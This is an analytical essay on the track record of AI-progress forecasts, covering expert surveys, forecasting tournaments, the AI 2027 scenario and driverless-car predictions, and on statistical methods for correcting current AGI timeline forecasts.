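Individual participants easily beat a sample of the educated public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that extends the current trend. Taking the median of all participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. There is weak evidence that this median beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat trend extrapolation. The rules had an advantage because many of the 38 questions were about rare events that didn't happen or quantities that change slowly. The comparison also pools all subjects, so it doesn't show whether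 extending trends would have predicted the AI scores.

Participants' short-range accuracy had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. We therefore can't settle the long-range questions by deferring to the most accurate participants. These were estimates of risk, though, not of dates. A question closer to AI timelines is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by 2030 that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%.

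### Thirty-two tasks from the 2016 survey

A longer record comes from AI Impacts' first survey, which asked 352 AI researchers in 2016 when AI would be able to do each of 32 narrower tasks, such as folding laundry, writing a high-school essay or winning at the video game Angry Birds. In *Through a Glass Darkly*, Alexander compared their 50% dates with what had happened by June 2023. He found that the researchers had placed six tasks too early and six too late, and saw no consistent bias.

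This count is biased toward early arrivals, because in June 2023 a task with a 50% date of 2026 could enter it only by arriving early. All six tasks that arrived early had that date. On the 11 tasks with dates up to the end of 2023, the researchers seem too optimistic. Two arrived on time, three came up to a year late, and six had not arrived, though one of those had a few months left. But counting only these 11 is also biased, because it leaves out every task the researchers thought was far away.

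A fairer test uses all 32 tasks, including those still open. If Fᵢ(t) is the forecast probability that task i arrives within t years, the expected number of arrivals is

E[N(t)] = F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + F₃₂(t).

The survey's median answers give the number of years until each task had a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being achieved. For beating the best players at the video game StarCraft, these were 2, 5 and 10 years. A straight line between the last two gives a 66% chance within seven years. Doing the same for every task and adding up the probabilities gives about 13 expected arrivals by mid-2023, compared with the 11 that Alexander counted. The table shows what the total would have been if every task had taken longer or shorter than forecast by the same factor.

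| Actual waits compared with forecast waits | Expected arrivals by mid-2023 |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times as long | 7 |
| As forecast | 13 |
| Two-thirds as long | 19 |

The actual count of 11 is what we would expect if waits were about a tenth longer than forecast, a difference too small to matter. Chance alone would give the count a standard deviation of about 2.4 if the tasks were independent, and a larger one if they depend on the same advances, because they would then vary together. So the test gives no reason to move these researchers' dates, although it can't rule out a moderate bias in either direction.

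The result also depends on who judges whether AI has achieved each task. Alexander marked transcribing speech as well as a person and reconstructing a three-dimensional scene from video as achieved in his table for the 2016 survey, but not in his table for a later survey. Without those two tasks, the count falls to 9, which fits waits about 1.3 times as long as forecast. If a more generous judge counted 15, the best fit would be waits about a sixth shorter than forecast. A few disputed tasks can therefore change whether the correction lengthens or shortens the forecasts.

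Much of this can be disputed. AlphaStar, a system from the AI company DeepMind, could beat 99.8% of human StarCraft players in 2019 but not the champion, so whether it met the milestone depends on who counts as the "best human players". Another task was to write a sorting program from a description and some examples, but language models had already seen many such programs in training. AI Impacts also asked when each task would be *feasible*, meaning that one of the best-resourced laboratories could do it within a year if it chose to, so perhaps a laboratory that tried could have won at Angry Birds years ago.

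A total can be correct even when individual forecasts are far off, because early and late errors cancel out. Five of the six tasks achieved earlier than forecast involve speech, text or code, while the late ones include three video games and folding laundry. The grading is also more than three years old, and the forecasts gave nine of the tasks still open at that point a 50% chance of being achieved by 2026. Grading all 32 tasks again would test the 2016 forecasts better than either of Alexander's counts.

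### The same questions six years later

AI Impacts asked researchers the same questions again in the summer of 2022. This time, by Alexander's count, nine tasks arrived earlier than the researchers' 50% dates, and none arrived on time or later. The researchers had given eight of the nine less than a 10% chance of arriving as early as they did.

The count of nine early tasks and no late ones exaggerates the bias, because every 50% date in the new survey was 2024 or later, so no task could have been late by June 2023. AI had also done some of the tasks before the survey. A poker program had beaten professionals in 2019, but the median respondent thought this would happen in 2027. Perhaps respondents assumed that nobody would ask about a task that AI had already done.

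The evidence from ChatGPT is harder to dismiss. Released about three months after the survey closed, it could do five more of the tasks by Alexander's grading. The researchers had expected these to take four to ten years. Because one product did all five, they are closer to one large surprise than to five separate ones.

Alexander suggests that many respondents pick a number of years that sounds reasonable for a hard but possible task, and give much the same number whenever they are asked. Over the six years between the surveys, the typical forecast date moved three years later. It would have moved six years later if respondents had always given the same number of years, and would not have moved if they had learned nothing new and kept their original date.

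If he is right, the direction of the error depends partly on when the survey takes place. Suppose respondents always say that a task is six years away, and it arrives in 2023. Those who answer in 2012 are five years too early, those who answer in 2017 are exactly right, and those who answer in 2022 are five years too late, although their method is equally uninformative each time. An analyst who measured the error in 2022 and used it to correct forecasts for a task that was still far off would move the date earlier when it should move later.

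### More recent forecasts of test scores

Panels have continued to underestimate AI progress on some benchmarks since then. In late 2025, the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* expected the best AI system to solve 14% of the hardest problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute concludes that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

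However, a reader pointed out that this set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers. A system that could solve 14% of such problems in general would get five or more out of 15 about one time in twenty, and the chance that at least one of several such systems would do so is higher. Earlier models had solved three of the problems between them, and GPT-5.2 added only two to that total. The forecast was still too low, because the institute will resolve the question using the highest score. But some of the five-year jump came from the small number of problems and from counting only the highest score, which favors lucky results.

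In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts and superforecasters about a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. The measure is the length of software task, in human working time, that an AI system completes 80% of the time. It stood at an hour and a half when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes. This was still below both medians, so the forecasts weren't yet wrong, but they allowed for little further improvement in the remaining months.

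The experts' answers also suggest how such underestimates happen. An increase from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is a doubling about every seven months. At that pace, AI would reach eight-hour tasks in the autumn of 2027, but the panel's 50% date for them was 2030, so these experts seem to expect the trend to slow down soon. They may be right, but forecasters who expect a slowdown before each new result will guess too low every time until the slowdown happens.

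Benchmark results sometimes fall short of forecasts. In its review *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, describes forecasters as a whole as having predicted too much progress. The review's author doesn't think forecasters should change their views much as a result.

### Human-level AI that hasn't arrived

Failed predictions of human-level AI seem to be the most relevant evidence that AI forecasts are too early. Individuals have named dates that passed without human-level AI, but no survey's combined forecast has reached its date yet. In 2018, AI Impacts knew of about 1,300 public predictions, of varying quality. *Forecasting AI Progress*, a 2022 paper by Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (not the 2020 panel study of the same name), cites that figure and counts 19 surveys on when human-level AI will arrive, the oldest from 1972.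 All 19 combined forecasts were for dates after 2030.

According to Platt's Law, a popular summary of the record named after Charles Platt, people always put transformative AI about 30 years away. Alexander points out that the 2016 survey doesn't fit this pattern, since respondents put HLMI 45 years away and the automation of all jobs 122 years away. Repeating the same distance also doesn't prove that the forecast was too early, as the example of the constant-hazard forecaster showed.

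Changes in the survey dates are no better evidence of the direction of error. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar survey in 2019, and 49 of their respondents had also answered in 2016. This group's 50% date for HLMI moved from 2062 to 2076, but the shift wasn't statistically significant in such a small group. The researchers who answered for the first time in 2019 gave 2060, close to the 2058 of the whole 2016 sample, although the 2019 definition was slightly easier to meet. But they gave earlier dates than the 2016 respondents for several narrower tasks, such as writing a bestselling novel, where the 50% date moved from 2059 to 2034.

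Sarma and colleagues report that forecasts have since moved earlier, including a 13-year shift between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. Someone who had moved AI dates later because of the 49 researchers' slip to 2076 would have gone in the opposite direction from the field.

### A fast scenario, marked by its authors

Forecasters who expect rapid progress have made the opposite error from the panels. *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, is a detailed scenario of how AI might develop through the end of 2027. The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that overall progress on the measurable quantities in 2025 ran at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that pace continued, each stage would take about 1.5 times as long as in the scenario (1/0.65), and a development predicted after two years would take a little more than three.

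The comparison is useful because the authors committed to so many numbers, although they also graded the results themselves. But a scenario is not a probability distribution. Eli Lifland, one of the authors, explains in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026) that they gave up some plausibility for detail. The scenario's overall timeline was similar to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. The 65% is therefore some evidence that this median was too early, but we can infer little from it about whether his range was too narrow.

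The average also hides differences that matter for a correction. One of the quantities was how much AI speeds up programmers. The AI Futures Project (2026) said its estimate for early 2025 had been too high because it was made before a METR study found AI slowing programmers down. Its revised estimate for late 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for early 2025. If the revised estimates are right, progress on this measure started from a lower point than the project had thought but wasn't necessarily slower afterwards. The right correction would then be to add less than a year to each forecast date, whereas a slower pace would require multiplying the time until each date.

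In a discussion on the blog Second Thoughts, however, one of the graders said that AI companies' revenue was ahead of the scenario and that the gap had widened since the grading.

### Driverless cars and robots

Some of the clearest failures are predictions by people who were building the product. *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026) lists 20 predictions about driverless cars that major executives had made by 2017. None of the 18 that had come due by the end of 2025 came true on time, and Brooks judges that none has come true since.

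The roboticist Rodney Brooks uses a strict definition of "driverless". Waymo was carrying passengers in five American cities with nobody at the wheel, but its cars ask remote staff for help when they are unsure. This reliance on staff matters in practice. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, cars at dark traffic lights requested help faster than staff could respond, and stationary Waymos blocked junctions. A more lenient judge might still accept that some of the executives' predictions had come true, though late.

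Brooks also scores his own predictions, which he published on 1 January 2018 and has promised to review every year until 2050. He predicted that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032. By the end of 2024, Waymo had a service in San Francisco that appeared to fit that description. Whether he was wrong again depends on whether a car that gets remote help counts as driverless. If it does, Brooks was too pessimistic about the same technology that the executives had been too optimistic about.

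He thinks his predictions were a little too optimistic overall, especially about robots. For example, he predicted a laboratory demonstration of a robot carrying a parcel from a van into a house no earlier than 2025, and nobody had shown one by the start of 2026. But a prediction of "no earlier than 2025" is wrong only if the event happens before then, so it would be correct even if the event happened in 2040. Most of his dated predictions have this form, which means they would reveal excessive caution more easily than excessive optimism. So his verdict depends on what he expected in 2018 as well as on what he wrote.

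### Early on tests, late in use?

The difference between tests and products could explain much of this record. Tests have clear questions and answers that a computer can check, so AI masters them sooner than people expect. Products arrive later than expected because they have to work reliably in unfamiliar conditions, win customers and satisfy regulators. Brooks makes the related point that people confuse the speed of research with the speed of large-scale use.

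The tournament results and the driverless car forecasts fit this explanation well, but the forecasters also differed. Most of the evidence about tests comes from panels with nothing to sell, while much of the evidence about products comes from executives. The table separates what was forecast from who forecast it.

| What was forecast | Panels and outside experts | Executives and forecasters who expect rapid progress |
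|---|---|---|
| Test scores and other technical measures | Mostly too late (2022 tournament, programming test) | Too early overall (*AI 2027*) |
| Products, use and revenue | Mixed (Brooks on taxis and robots) | Too early on driverless cars, too late on revenue (*AI 2027*) |

The direction of error seems to depend at least as much on the forecaster as on the subject. The two rows don't differ in the same way in both columns, as they would if tests always came earlier than forecast and products later. The 2016 survey doesn't fit that pattern either, since the tasks that came late included games with clear scores.

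Epoch AI found that people who expected HLMI before 2030 also tended to forecast higher benchmark scores than those who expected it later. This suggests that a forecaster's record on benchmarks could be evidence about her timeline. If she has underestimated benchmark progress, her HLMI date may be too late. But Epoch AI also notes that someone can expect rapid benchmark progress and still give a late date for HLMI because she thinks benchmark scores have little to do with it. Surprisingly high scores would not give her a reason to change that date.

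Even if the explanation were correct, it wouldn't show whether HLMI forecasts are too early or too late. Slow adoption doesn't delay HLMI, which is about feasibility, but slow progress in robotics does, because HLMI includes physical tasks.

There is little data for choosing between these explanations. Sarma and colleagues list the shortage of resolved forecasts among the main weaknesses of AI forecasting. The underestimates since 2022 mostly concern language models, and all 18 failures on the executives' list concern one product, so these are two sets of related errors rather than dozens of independent ones. Alexander warns that people on both sides use a poor record to move dates in the direction they already favour, each assuming only the other side is biased.

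A better study would ask the same people about both tests and products, as the Forecasting Research Institute has begun to do. In the survey that included the programming test, its panel also forecast the capacity of large data centres and the share of inexperienced people among new employees at 15 leading technology companies. The median expert expected capacity to grow from 36 gigawatts in 2024 to 92 by the end of 2030, and the share of inexperienced recruits to stay near 7% until 2040. Several of these questions also ask for a 2026 figure. Once those figures are known, researchers can check whether the experts who underestimated the programming score also underestimated the real-world changes.

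## Running the corrections on current AI timelines

Several groups have forecast more than once when AI will match people at all work, which provides enough data to try the correction methods that don't require knowing the outcome. The results give little support for moving the dates earlier or later. They suggest that some individual forecasters' ranges are too narrow, while the ranges from large surveys are already very wide.

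### How the dates have moved

The table gives 50% dates, with the time of each forecast in brackets. In the last two rows, AGI means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.

| Forecaster | Milestone and condition | 50% dates |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | HLMI, if science continues without major disruption | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023), 2042 (Dec 2024) |
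| AI Impacts surveys | FAOL, no condition | 2164 (2022), 2116 (2023), 2098 (Dec 2024) |
| 49 researchers asked twice | HLMI, same condition | 2062 (2016), 2076 (2019) |
| Metaculus | "Weakly general AI", no condition | 2028 (Oct 2022), Apr 2027 (Aug 2025), Nov 2027, Aug 2028 (Jul 2026) |
| Daniel Kokotajlo | AGI, condition unclear | 2070 (2018), 2050 and 2030 (2020), 2029 (2021), 2027 (2022), 2028 (Feb 2025), Dec 2030 (Jan 2026), mid-2029 (Apr 2026) |
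| Eli Lifland | AGI, condition unclear | 2060 (2021), 2050 (2022), 2038, 2035 and 2032 (2024), 2031, 2033 and 2035 (2025), Jan 2035 (Jan 2026), mid-2033 (Apr 2026) |

The dates for Kokotajlo and Lifland, two of the people behind *AI 2027*, come from the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The April figures include the shift of about 1.5 years that *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports for both.

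Both have since moved much further. In November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows AI down. At that point, a company would rather rely only on AI researchers than on the best human researchers without AI. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AGI, as the table defines it, arrives before 2028. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, the blogger thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%.

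The Forecasting Research Institute's expert forecasts appear to have changed little between 2022 and 2026, though the comparison is rough. Hadshar (2023), in *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?*, reports that experts in the institute's 2022 tournament gave a 45.5% chance that Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2050 that AGI exists, and an 85% chance that he would by 2100. In the institute's 2026 survey, experts gave an 80% chance that most of its panel will agree by 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date, conditional on that happening, implies a 40% chance by 2050. But the questions and respondents differed, and at most 15 experts answered the Bostrom question.

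### Does one revision predict the next?

Nordhaus's test can give either sign for b on the HLMI surveys, because their three revisions (1, 13 and 5 years earlier) make only two consecutive pairs. If the regression includes a constant, b is −0.67, so revisions tend to reverse. Without a constant, b is 0.46, so revisions tend to continue, and the correction moves HLMI from 2042 to 2038.

The 49 researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 supply only one revision, so there is no pair of revisions to compare. Their answers are still useful because the same people answered the same question, so a change in who responded can't explain the revision. Their median wait for HLMI grew from 46 years to 57, which made the expected date 14 years later. Under a constant hazard, the wait would have stayed at 46 years and the date would have slipped by only about three. These researchers seem to have become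 more doubtful about HLMI, but *Forecasting AI Progress* found that a group this small could have moved that far by chance. Only 84 of the 352 people who took the 2016 survey replied in 2019, and the survey team could match the answers of only 49 of them.

On Metaculus, the median slipped by seven months and then by nine. That single pair gives a b of 1.3 without a constant, which implies the date would slip by more each time, forever. The passage of time is a simpler explanation for most of the slip. About eleven months passed between August 2025 and July 2026, so a constant-hazard forecaster would have moved the date by eleven of those sixteen months. The median is also back in 2028, where it was in October 2022.

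Lifland's nine revisions make the best series. Regressing each on the one before, without a constant, gives a b of about 0.63. We can test the correction by applying it at two past dates. In November 2025 he had just moved his date two years later, to 2035. His record up to then gives a b of 0.64, so the formula would have added another 3.5 years, for 2039. But in April 2026 he had just moved his date 1.5 years earlier, to mid-2033. Applied then, the formula would have subtracted another 2.5 years, for the start of 2031, and his next large revision was in that direction. The correction therefore worked in one of the two cases, and even there it only anticipated his later opinion, which may not be right.

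Kokotajlo's series shows how fragile such estimates are. Counting every dated statement, including repeats, his b is 0.52, but it drops to 0.03 without the pairs that start from one of his two 20-year jumps in 2018–2020. One of those jumps is partly an artefact of converting probabilities into medians. In 2018 he gave human-level AI a 30% chance by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave it 40%. The AI Futures Project later tentatively converted these answers into medians of 2070 and 2050.

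Probabilities for a fixed year avoid this problem, and the movement test also needs them. A straight line between the 2022 survey's 10% and 50% dates gives a 33% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2023 survey put that chance at 50%. The movement, which is the square of the change, is about 0.03, a hundredth of the total that Augenblick and Rabin recommend before drawing conclusions.

### How wide the ranges should have been

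Waiting times for AI milestones have long tails, so the total-variance check works better on the logarithm of the wait, with the same s as in the formula for borrowed ratios.

Grace and colleagues give 10% dates for both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 2029 and 2027. Counting years from 2023, the distance between the 10% and 50% dates implies an s of 1.42 for the 2022 survey and 1.40 for the 2023 survey. The median moved from 37 years away to 24, or 0.43 on the log scale. The 2022 forecast should therefore have had an s of

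√(1.40² + 0.43²) = 1.46,

which is 3% more than it had. A 13-year revision in little more than a year looks dramatic, but the survey's curve was wide enough to allow for it. Much of that width comes from disagreement between respondents, so this doesn't clear the individuals of overconfidence.

For individuals, we can use forecasts of an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead published their ranges in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (August 2026).

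| Forecaster | 10% date | 50% date | 90% date | 50% date in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Jan 2027 | Nov 2027 | Apr 2030 | late 2029 |
| Lifland | Jun 2027 | Jan 2030 | Oct 2070 | early 2032 |
| Halstead | Jan 2027 | Jan 2029 | Jan 2050 | none |

Kokotajlo and Lifland both moved their medians about two years earlier between January and August. Kokotajlo's August range implies an s of 0.85. Counting from August, his median went from 39 months away to 15, a shift of ln(39/15) = 0.96. By the check, his January s should have been √(0.85² + 0.96²) = 1.28, making that forecast about 1.5 times as wide as his August one. If it wasn't that wide, and he hasn't changed his methods, his August range should be widened by the same factor, to run from November 2026 to January 2033.

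The same calculation widens Lifland's range by less than a tenth, because he already gave a one-in-ten chance to dates after 2070. A two-year revision is good evidence of overconfidence only if the original forecast was narrow.

One path can't establish that Kokotajlo's range was too narrow, but other evidence also suggests it was. According to the November update, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past. From this, Lifland and colleagues inferred that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive of their model's forecasts had given a speed-up that large by November a probability of under 4%. But METR's estimate is uncertain, and METR would not be surprised by a total speed-up of only 1.3. In that case, AI would account for a factor of about 1.2, and the forecast would look much better.

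### Linked answers and rewarded agreement

Making the December 2024 answers on HLMI and FAOL agree would move HLMI later than 2042 and FAOL earlier than 2098.

The 2022 tournament has smaller inconsistencies. In a survey afterwards, superforecasters gave a 3.8% chance that the world economy will grow by more than 15% in some year up to 2070, but only a 3% chance for the longer period up to 2100. The nearest coherent answer is 3.4% for both, which makes no practical difference. Answers given in words conflict more with the stated probabilities. About 36% of the experts put AGI by 2070 at 50% or more, yet 61% agreed that AGI will arise by the end of 2072. Hadshar also notes that the same superforecasters gave an "advanced AI" a 50% chance by 2060 but AGI only 13% by 2070. The advanced AI had to pass a long Turing test and some coding and game tests, while AGI had to replace human labour cheaply,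 so both answers can be coherent. They imply a large gap between passing tests and doing jobs, similar to the gap AI Impacts respondents see between tasks and occupations.

The tournament's peer scoring also covered AI dates. Over the four months, the standard deviation of the superforecasters' median dates for advanced AI fell by 38%, while that of the nine AI experts rose by 35%. The superforecasters may have learned from each other, or they may have moved towards what they thought others would say. Their final median of 2060 doesn't show which explanation is right, so an analyst who took their agreement as precision would narrow the range without good reason.

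### One forecast, five reference classes

Applying a borrowed ratio to a forecast always produces a new date. The table applies five such ratios to the survey's HLMI date, which was 18 years away in 2024, and to Kokotajlo's Automated Coder date, which was 15 months away in August 2026.

| Reference class | Ratio of actual to forecast wait | HLMI (2042) becomes | Automated Coder (Nov 2027) becomes |
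|---|---|---|---|
| AI tasks from the 2016 survey, including those still open in 2022 | about 2 | 2060 | Feb 2029 |
| British public equipment and development projects | 1.54 | 2052 | Jul 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, overall pace in August 2026 | 1.33 | 2048 | Apr 2028 |
| *AI 2027*, AI's speed-up of research in November 2026 | 0.79 | 2038 | Aug 2027 |
| Poker, from the 2016 survey | 0.61 | 2035 | May 2027 |

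The top and bottom rows come from the same survey. Researchers in 2016 gave AI a 50% chance of beating top poker players by mid-2021, and it did so in July 2019. Their forecast for AI mastering Atari games was late 2033, and it did so in 2020. But the respondents' forecasts implied 3.92 achievements by the start of 2022, and *Forecasting AI Progress* counted only these two. Looking only at the successes would therefore wrongly suggest that AI generally arrives earlier than forecast. If expected achievements accumulate steadily, two were due about halfway through the period, so the typical wait was nearly twice as long as forecast. Neither ratio is reliable. The forecasts were consistent with anything from one to seven achievements, and Alexander's count in mid-2023, after ChatGPT's release, lowered the nearly twofold ratio to about 1.1.

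*AI 2027* also yields ratios both above and below 1. In August, the project's team judged that reality was moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's speed. At 75%, every wait becomes a third longer, a ratio of 1.33. In November, the team calculated from METR's report that AI's acceleration of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Progress expected 24 months after publication had come after 19, a ratio of 0.79. In the project's first grading, a closely related measure had been among the furthest behind, at 17% of the predicted level, according to a discussion on Second Thoughts. The ratio fell from above 1 to below 1 within a year partly because METR provided a better measurement.

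Each reference class fits AI imperfectly. The public projects have a large record, but some causes of their delays don't apply to HLMI. Earlier AI tasks involve the same technology and kind of respondent, but in the 2019 survey, people's dates for narrow tasks had no significant correlation with their dates for human-level AI, so an error about poker may be a poor guide to errors about HLMI. The *AI 2027* ratios suit forecasts by the scenario's own authors, since they measure those people's errors over the last year or two. Applying them to an 18-year wait is much harder to justify.

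An analyst also risks correcting a forecast twice. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* explains that Kokotajlo had already used the 75% pace when he set his August date, so applying the ratio again would double-count the evidence. Survey respondents don't explain their dates, so an analyst can't tell whether they have already allowed for past optimism.

### What the methods recommend

| Method | Data it needs | Does AI supply them? | Date | Spread |
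|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlated revisions | Many revisions by one forecaster | Barely (Lifland's nine) | Right direction once, wrong once | Nothing |
| Movement test | Yearly probabilities on many questions | No | Nothing | Nothing |
| Total variance | A date and a range each time | For one pair of surveys, partly for two individuals | Nothing | Surveys 3% wider, Kokotajlo about 50%, Lifland under 10% |
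| Coherence repair | Linked answers | Yes | HLMI later, FAOL earlier | Depends on how analysts combine them |
| Peer scores | Many similar questions, independent errors | No | Nothing | Can make it misleadingly narrow |
| Borrowed ratios | A class that resembles AI | Disputed | HLMI anywhere from 2035 to 2060 | Wider if the class is in doubt |
| Statistical recalibration | Old long-range probabilities with outcomes | No | Nothing | Nothing |

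Coherence repair is the only strict method that clearly changes a forecast date, and it relies on the assumption that HLMI and FAOL are nearly the same event.

### When the question or the panel changes

We can learn about a forecaster from a revision only if the question stays the same. When the AI Futures Project published a new model, several newspapers overstated the revision by comparing the model's output with 2027, the most likely year in the old forecast, rather than with the old median. The AI Futures Project points out that Kokotajlo's median was already 2028 when *AI 2027* appeared, and Lifland's was 2031. Forecasts of arrival dates have a long late tail, so the most likely year usually comes before the median. Comparing an old most likely year with a new median will therefore usually show a delay even if nobody has changed their mind. Part of the reported delay was real, since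 the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the previous model had.

The AI Impacts surveys kept their wording but changed their panel, from authors at two conferences in 2016 and 2022 to authors at six venues since. Grace and colleagues saw no notable effect on opinion from this change. A slower change may matter more. Portfolio reports that leading AI companies now publish less in those venues, so their researchers are probably under-represented. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, interviewed 25 researchers in 2025 and found academics more sceptical of explosive growth than people at the leading laboratories. If sceptics make up a growing share of respondents, the survey's dates have moved earlier by less than opinion in the field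 as a whole. Nobody knows how much less, and the missing researchers are not necessarily better forecasters.

Different milestones can also seem to move by different amounts for the same reason. Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the forecast for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, while forecasts for the 32 narrower tasks moved only one year earlier on average. But the wait for HLMI fell from 38 years to 24, or by 37%. A task that was six years away in 2022 and moved one year earlier had its wait cut by about the same percentage, counting the fourteen months between the surveys. Respondents may have decided that everything will take about a third less time.

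### Forecasts that assume no pause

Most of these forecasts are conditional. Respondents to the HLMI question are told to assume no major disruption to science, and since August 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what happens if AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its documentation implied that the forecasts allowed for non-technical slowdowns, but some of its forecasters explicitly assumed there would be none. Part of the change between January and August could come from settling on one condition. If so, the total-variance check overstates how much Kokotajlo changed his mind about the technology.

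The condition stopped being a formality in 2026. OpenAI announced in August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and in September it paused training of its latest models again. To turn a conditional forecast F into an ordinary one, an analyst needs the probability wᵈ of each possible delay d:

P(T ≤ t) = Σ wᵈ F(t − d).

Suppose there is a 40% chance that laboratories stop all progress for a year, starting at once, and a 60% chance that they never stop (invented numbers). Kokotajlo's August forecast gives the Automated Coder a 50% chance by November 2027. With a year's pause, the chance by that date is only what he would otherwise give to the first three months, about 3%. The combined probability is

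0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 3% = 31%,

and the median moves six months later, to May 2028. A pause of two weeks would hardly change it.

An evaluator who ignored the condition would blame a late arrival after a pause on timing optimism. The opposite mistake is to excuse every forecast that was too early by pointing to some pause, however short. To prevent both, forecasters could state in advance how long a pause must last to void their forecast. The HLMI question leaves open whether a deliberate pause counts as a "major negative disruption".

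The forecasts may also affect whether a pause happens. Lifland and colleagues present their 2027 date as a reason to stop or slow frontier development. If governments took the advice, the date would pass without a superhuman researcher, even though the forecast could have been right about what would otherwise have happened. Sarma and colleagues list this problem among the limitations of current forecasting.

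### Many forecasters, one report

In November 2026 many people moved their dates earlier within days of each other. Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported that experts said superintelligent AI may arrive as soon as 2027. According to thezvi, the shift was largely a reaction to the METR report. If so, ten forecasters who moved together provide roughly as much evidence about how people revise as one forecaster would, and peer scores would reward them for agreeing.

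He also argues that these updates "feel like people fixing their failure to update previously", since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace of development. Nordhaus's test is meant to detect this kind of slow updating. The criticism has some merit, but a forecaster may reasonably discount companies' claims about their own progress until an outside organisation has checked them. We would need to check whether the same people were equally slow to accept news that pointed to later dates.

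Agreement between methods can mislead in the same way. Sarma and colleagues argue that surveys, prediction markets and models based on computing power have all moved to earlier dates, and that this agreement strengthens the evidence. But the people who answer surveys and trade on markets read about the models. Lifland admits that he moved his date in 2024 at least partly because he was spending time with people who expected AGI sooner. In August the AI Futures Project extrapolated three different quantities (the length of tasks AI can do, its effect on programmers' speed, and AI companies' revenue) and got similar dates for the Automated Coder. Kokotajlo became slightly more confident as a result, although he had chosen the inputs for all three. Within three months, the METR report's results did not match the model's predictions.

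### When AI speeds up AI research

Ratios taken from the past could be badly misleading if AI begins to do AI research, because progress would then depend on how advanced AI already is. Of the 25 researchers in Field and colleagues' study, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks, but they disagreed about when it will happen.

A simple model from the August update shows what this does to errors. Let u be the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. The model assumes that u − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates are that u is 2 now, that u − 1 doubles every five months, and that the Automated Coder corresponds to a u of 20. The wait is then

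5 × log₂(19 / 1) = 21 months,

which gives May 2028. If AI really speeds programmers up by a factor of only 1.2, the top of the range in a METR study that probably underestimated the effect, the wait becomes 5 × log₂(19 / 0.2) = 33 months. The date slips by a year, and it would slip by the same year if the target were a u of 200. An error about the starting point therefore calls for adding a fixed time. An error about the doubling time calls for multiplying, since doubling every 3.6 months instead of five shortens the whole wait by 28%. A single ratio from past projects mixes up these two kinds of error.

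The feedback could also make a narrow range even less safe. When progress accelerates, a small difference in the rate can move the arrival from next year to several years away. In November the project kept only the model runs that matched a speed-up of 1.7, and their median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. The runs behind the February date were very unlikely under the August forecast, and the authors are still investigating why the model was wrong. They could be right to trust those runs now, but the model has just failed a test, which makes it a poor basis for a precise date.

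### Whether to correct anyway

Leaving a forecast alone means choosing a ratio of exactly 1 and trusting the stated range, although experts' ranges have usually been too narrow. Forecasters already make such corrections by hand before the milestone is reached. Halstead's version of the model gave the Automated Coder a 70% chance of arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. He thought this was too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%, which correspond to a γ of about 0.5 and 0.6 in the two-outcome recalibration formula. Lifland made his forecast in *AI 2027* later than his model's output to allow for unknown mistakes, and he now thinks the later date looks more accurate.

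The case against borrowing a correction is that it only reflects the analyst's choice of class. The same survey date becomes 2060 or 2035 depending on whether the analyst counts the tasks that were still open, and none of that 25-year difference comes from new evidence about HLMI. Two analysts who disagree about the class could instead argue about running costs, robots or the pace of research, which bear directly on AI. A precise multiplier can also make a guessed correction look as if it had been measured.

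This objection is convincing for the date but much less so for the range. If an analyst can't choose between ratios of 2 and 0.61 and weights them equally, their average on a log scale is 1.1, so the HLMI date moves only from 2042 to 2044. Doubt about the class adds to the spread, but only slightly for the 2023 survey, whose s was already 1.40 and rises to about 1.5. For Kokotajlo's August forecast, s rises from 0.85 to just over 1. His median moves by about a month, while his 90% date for the Automated Coder moves from April 2030 to late 2031.
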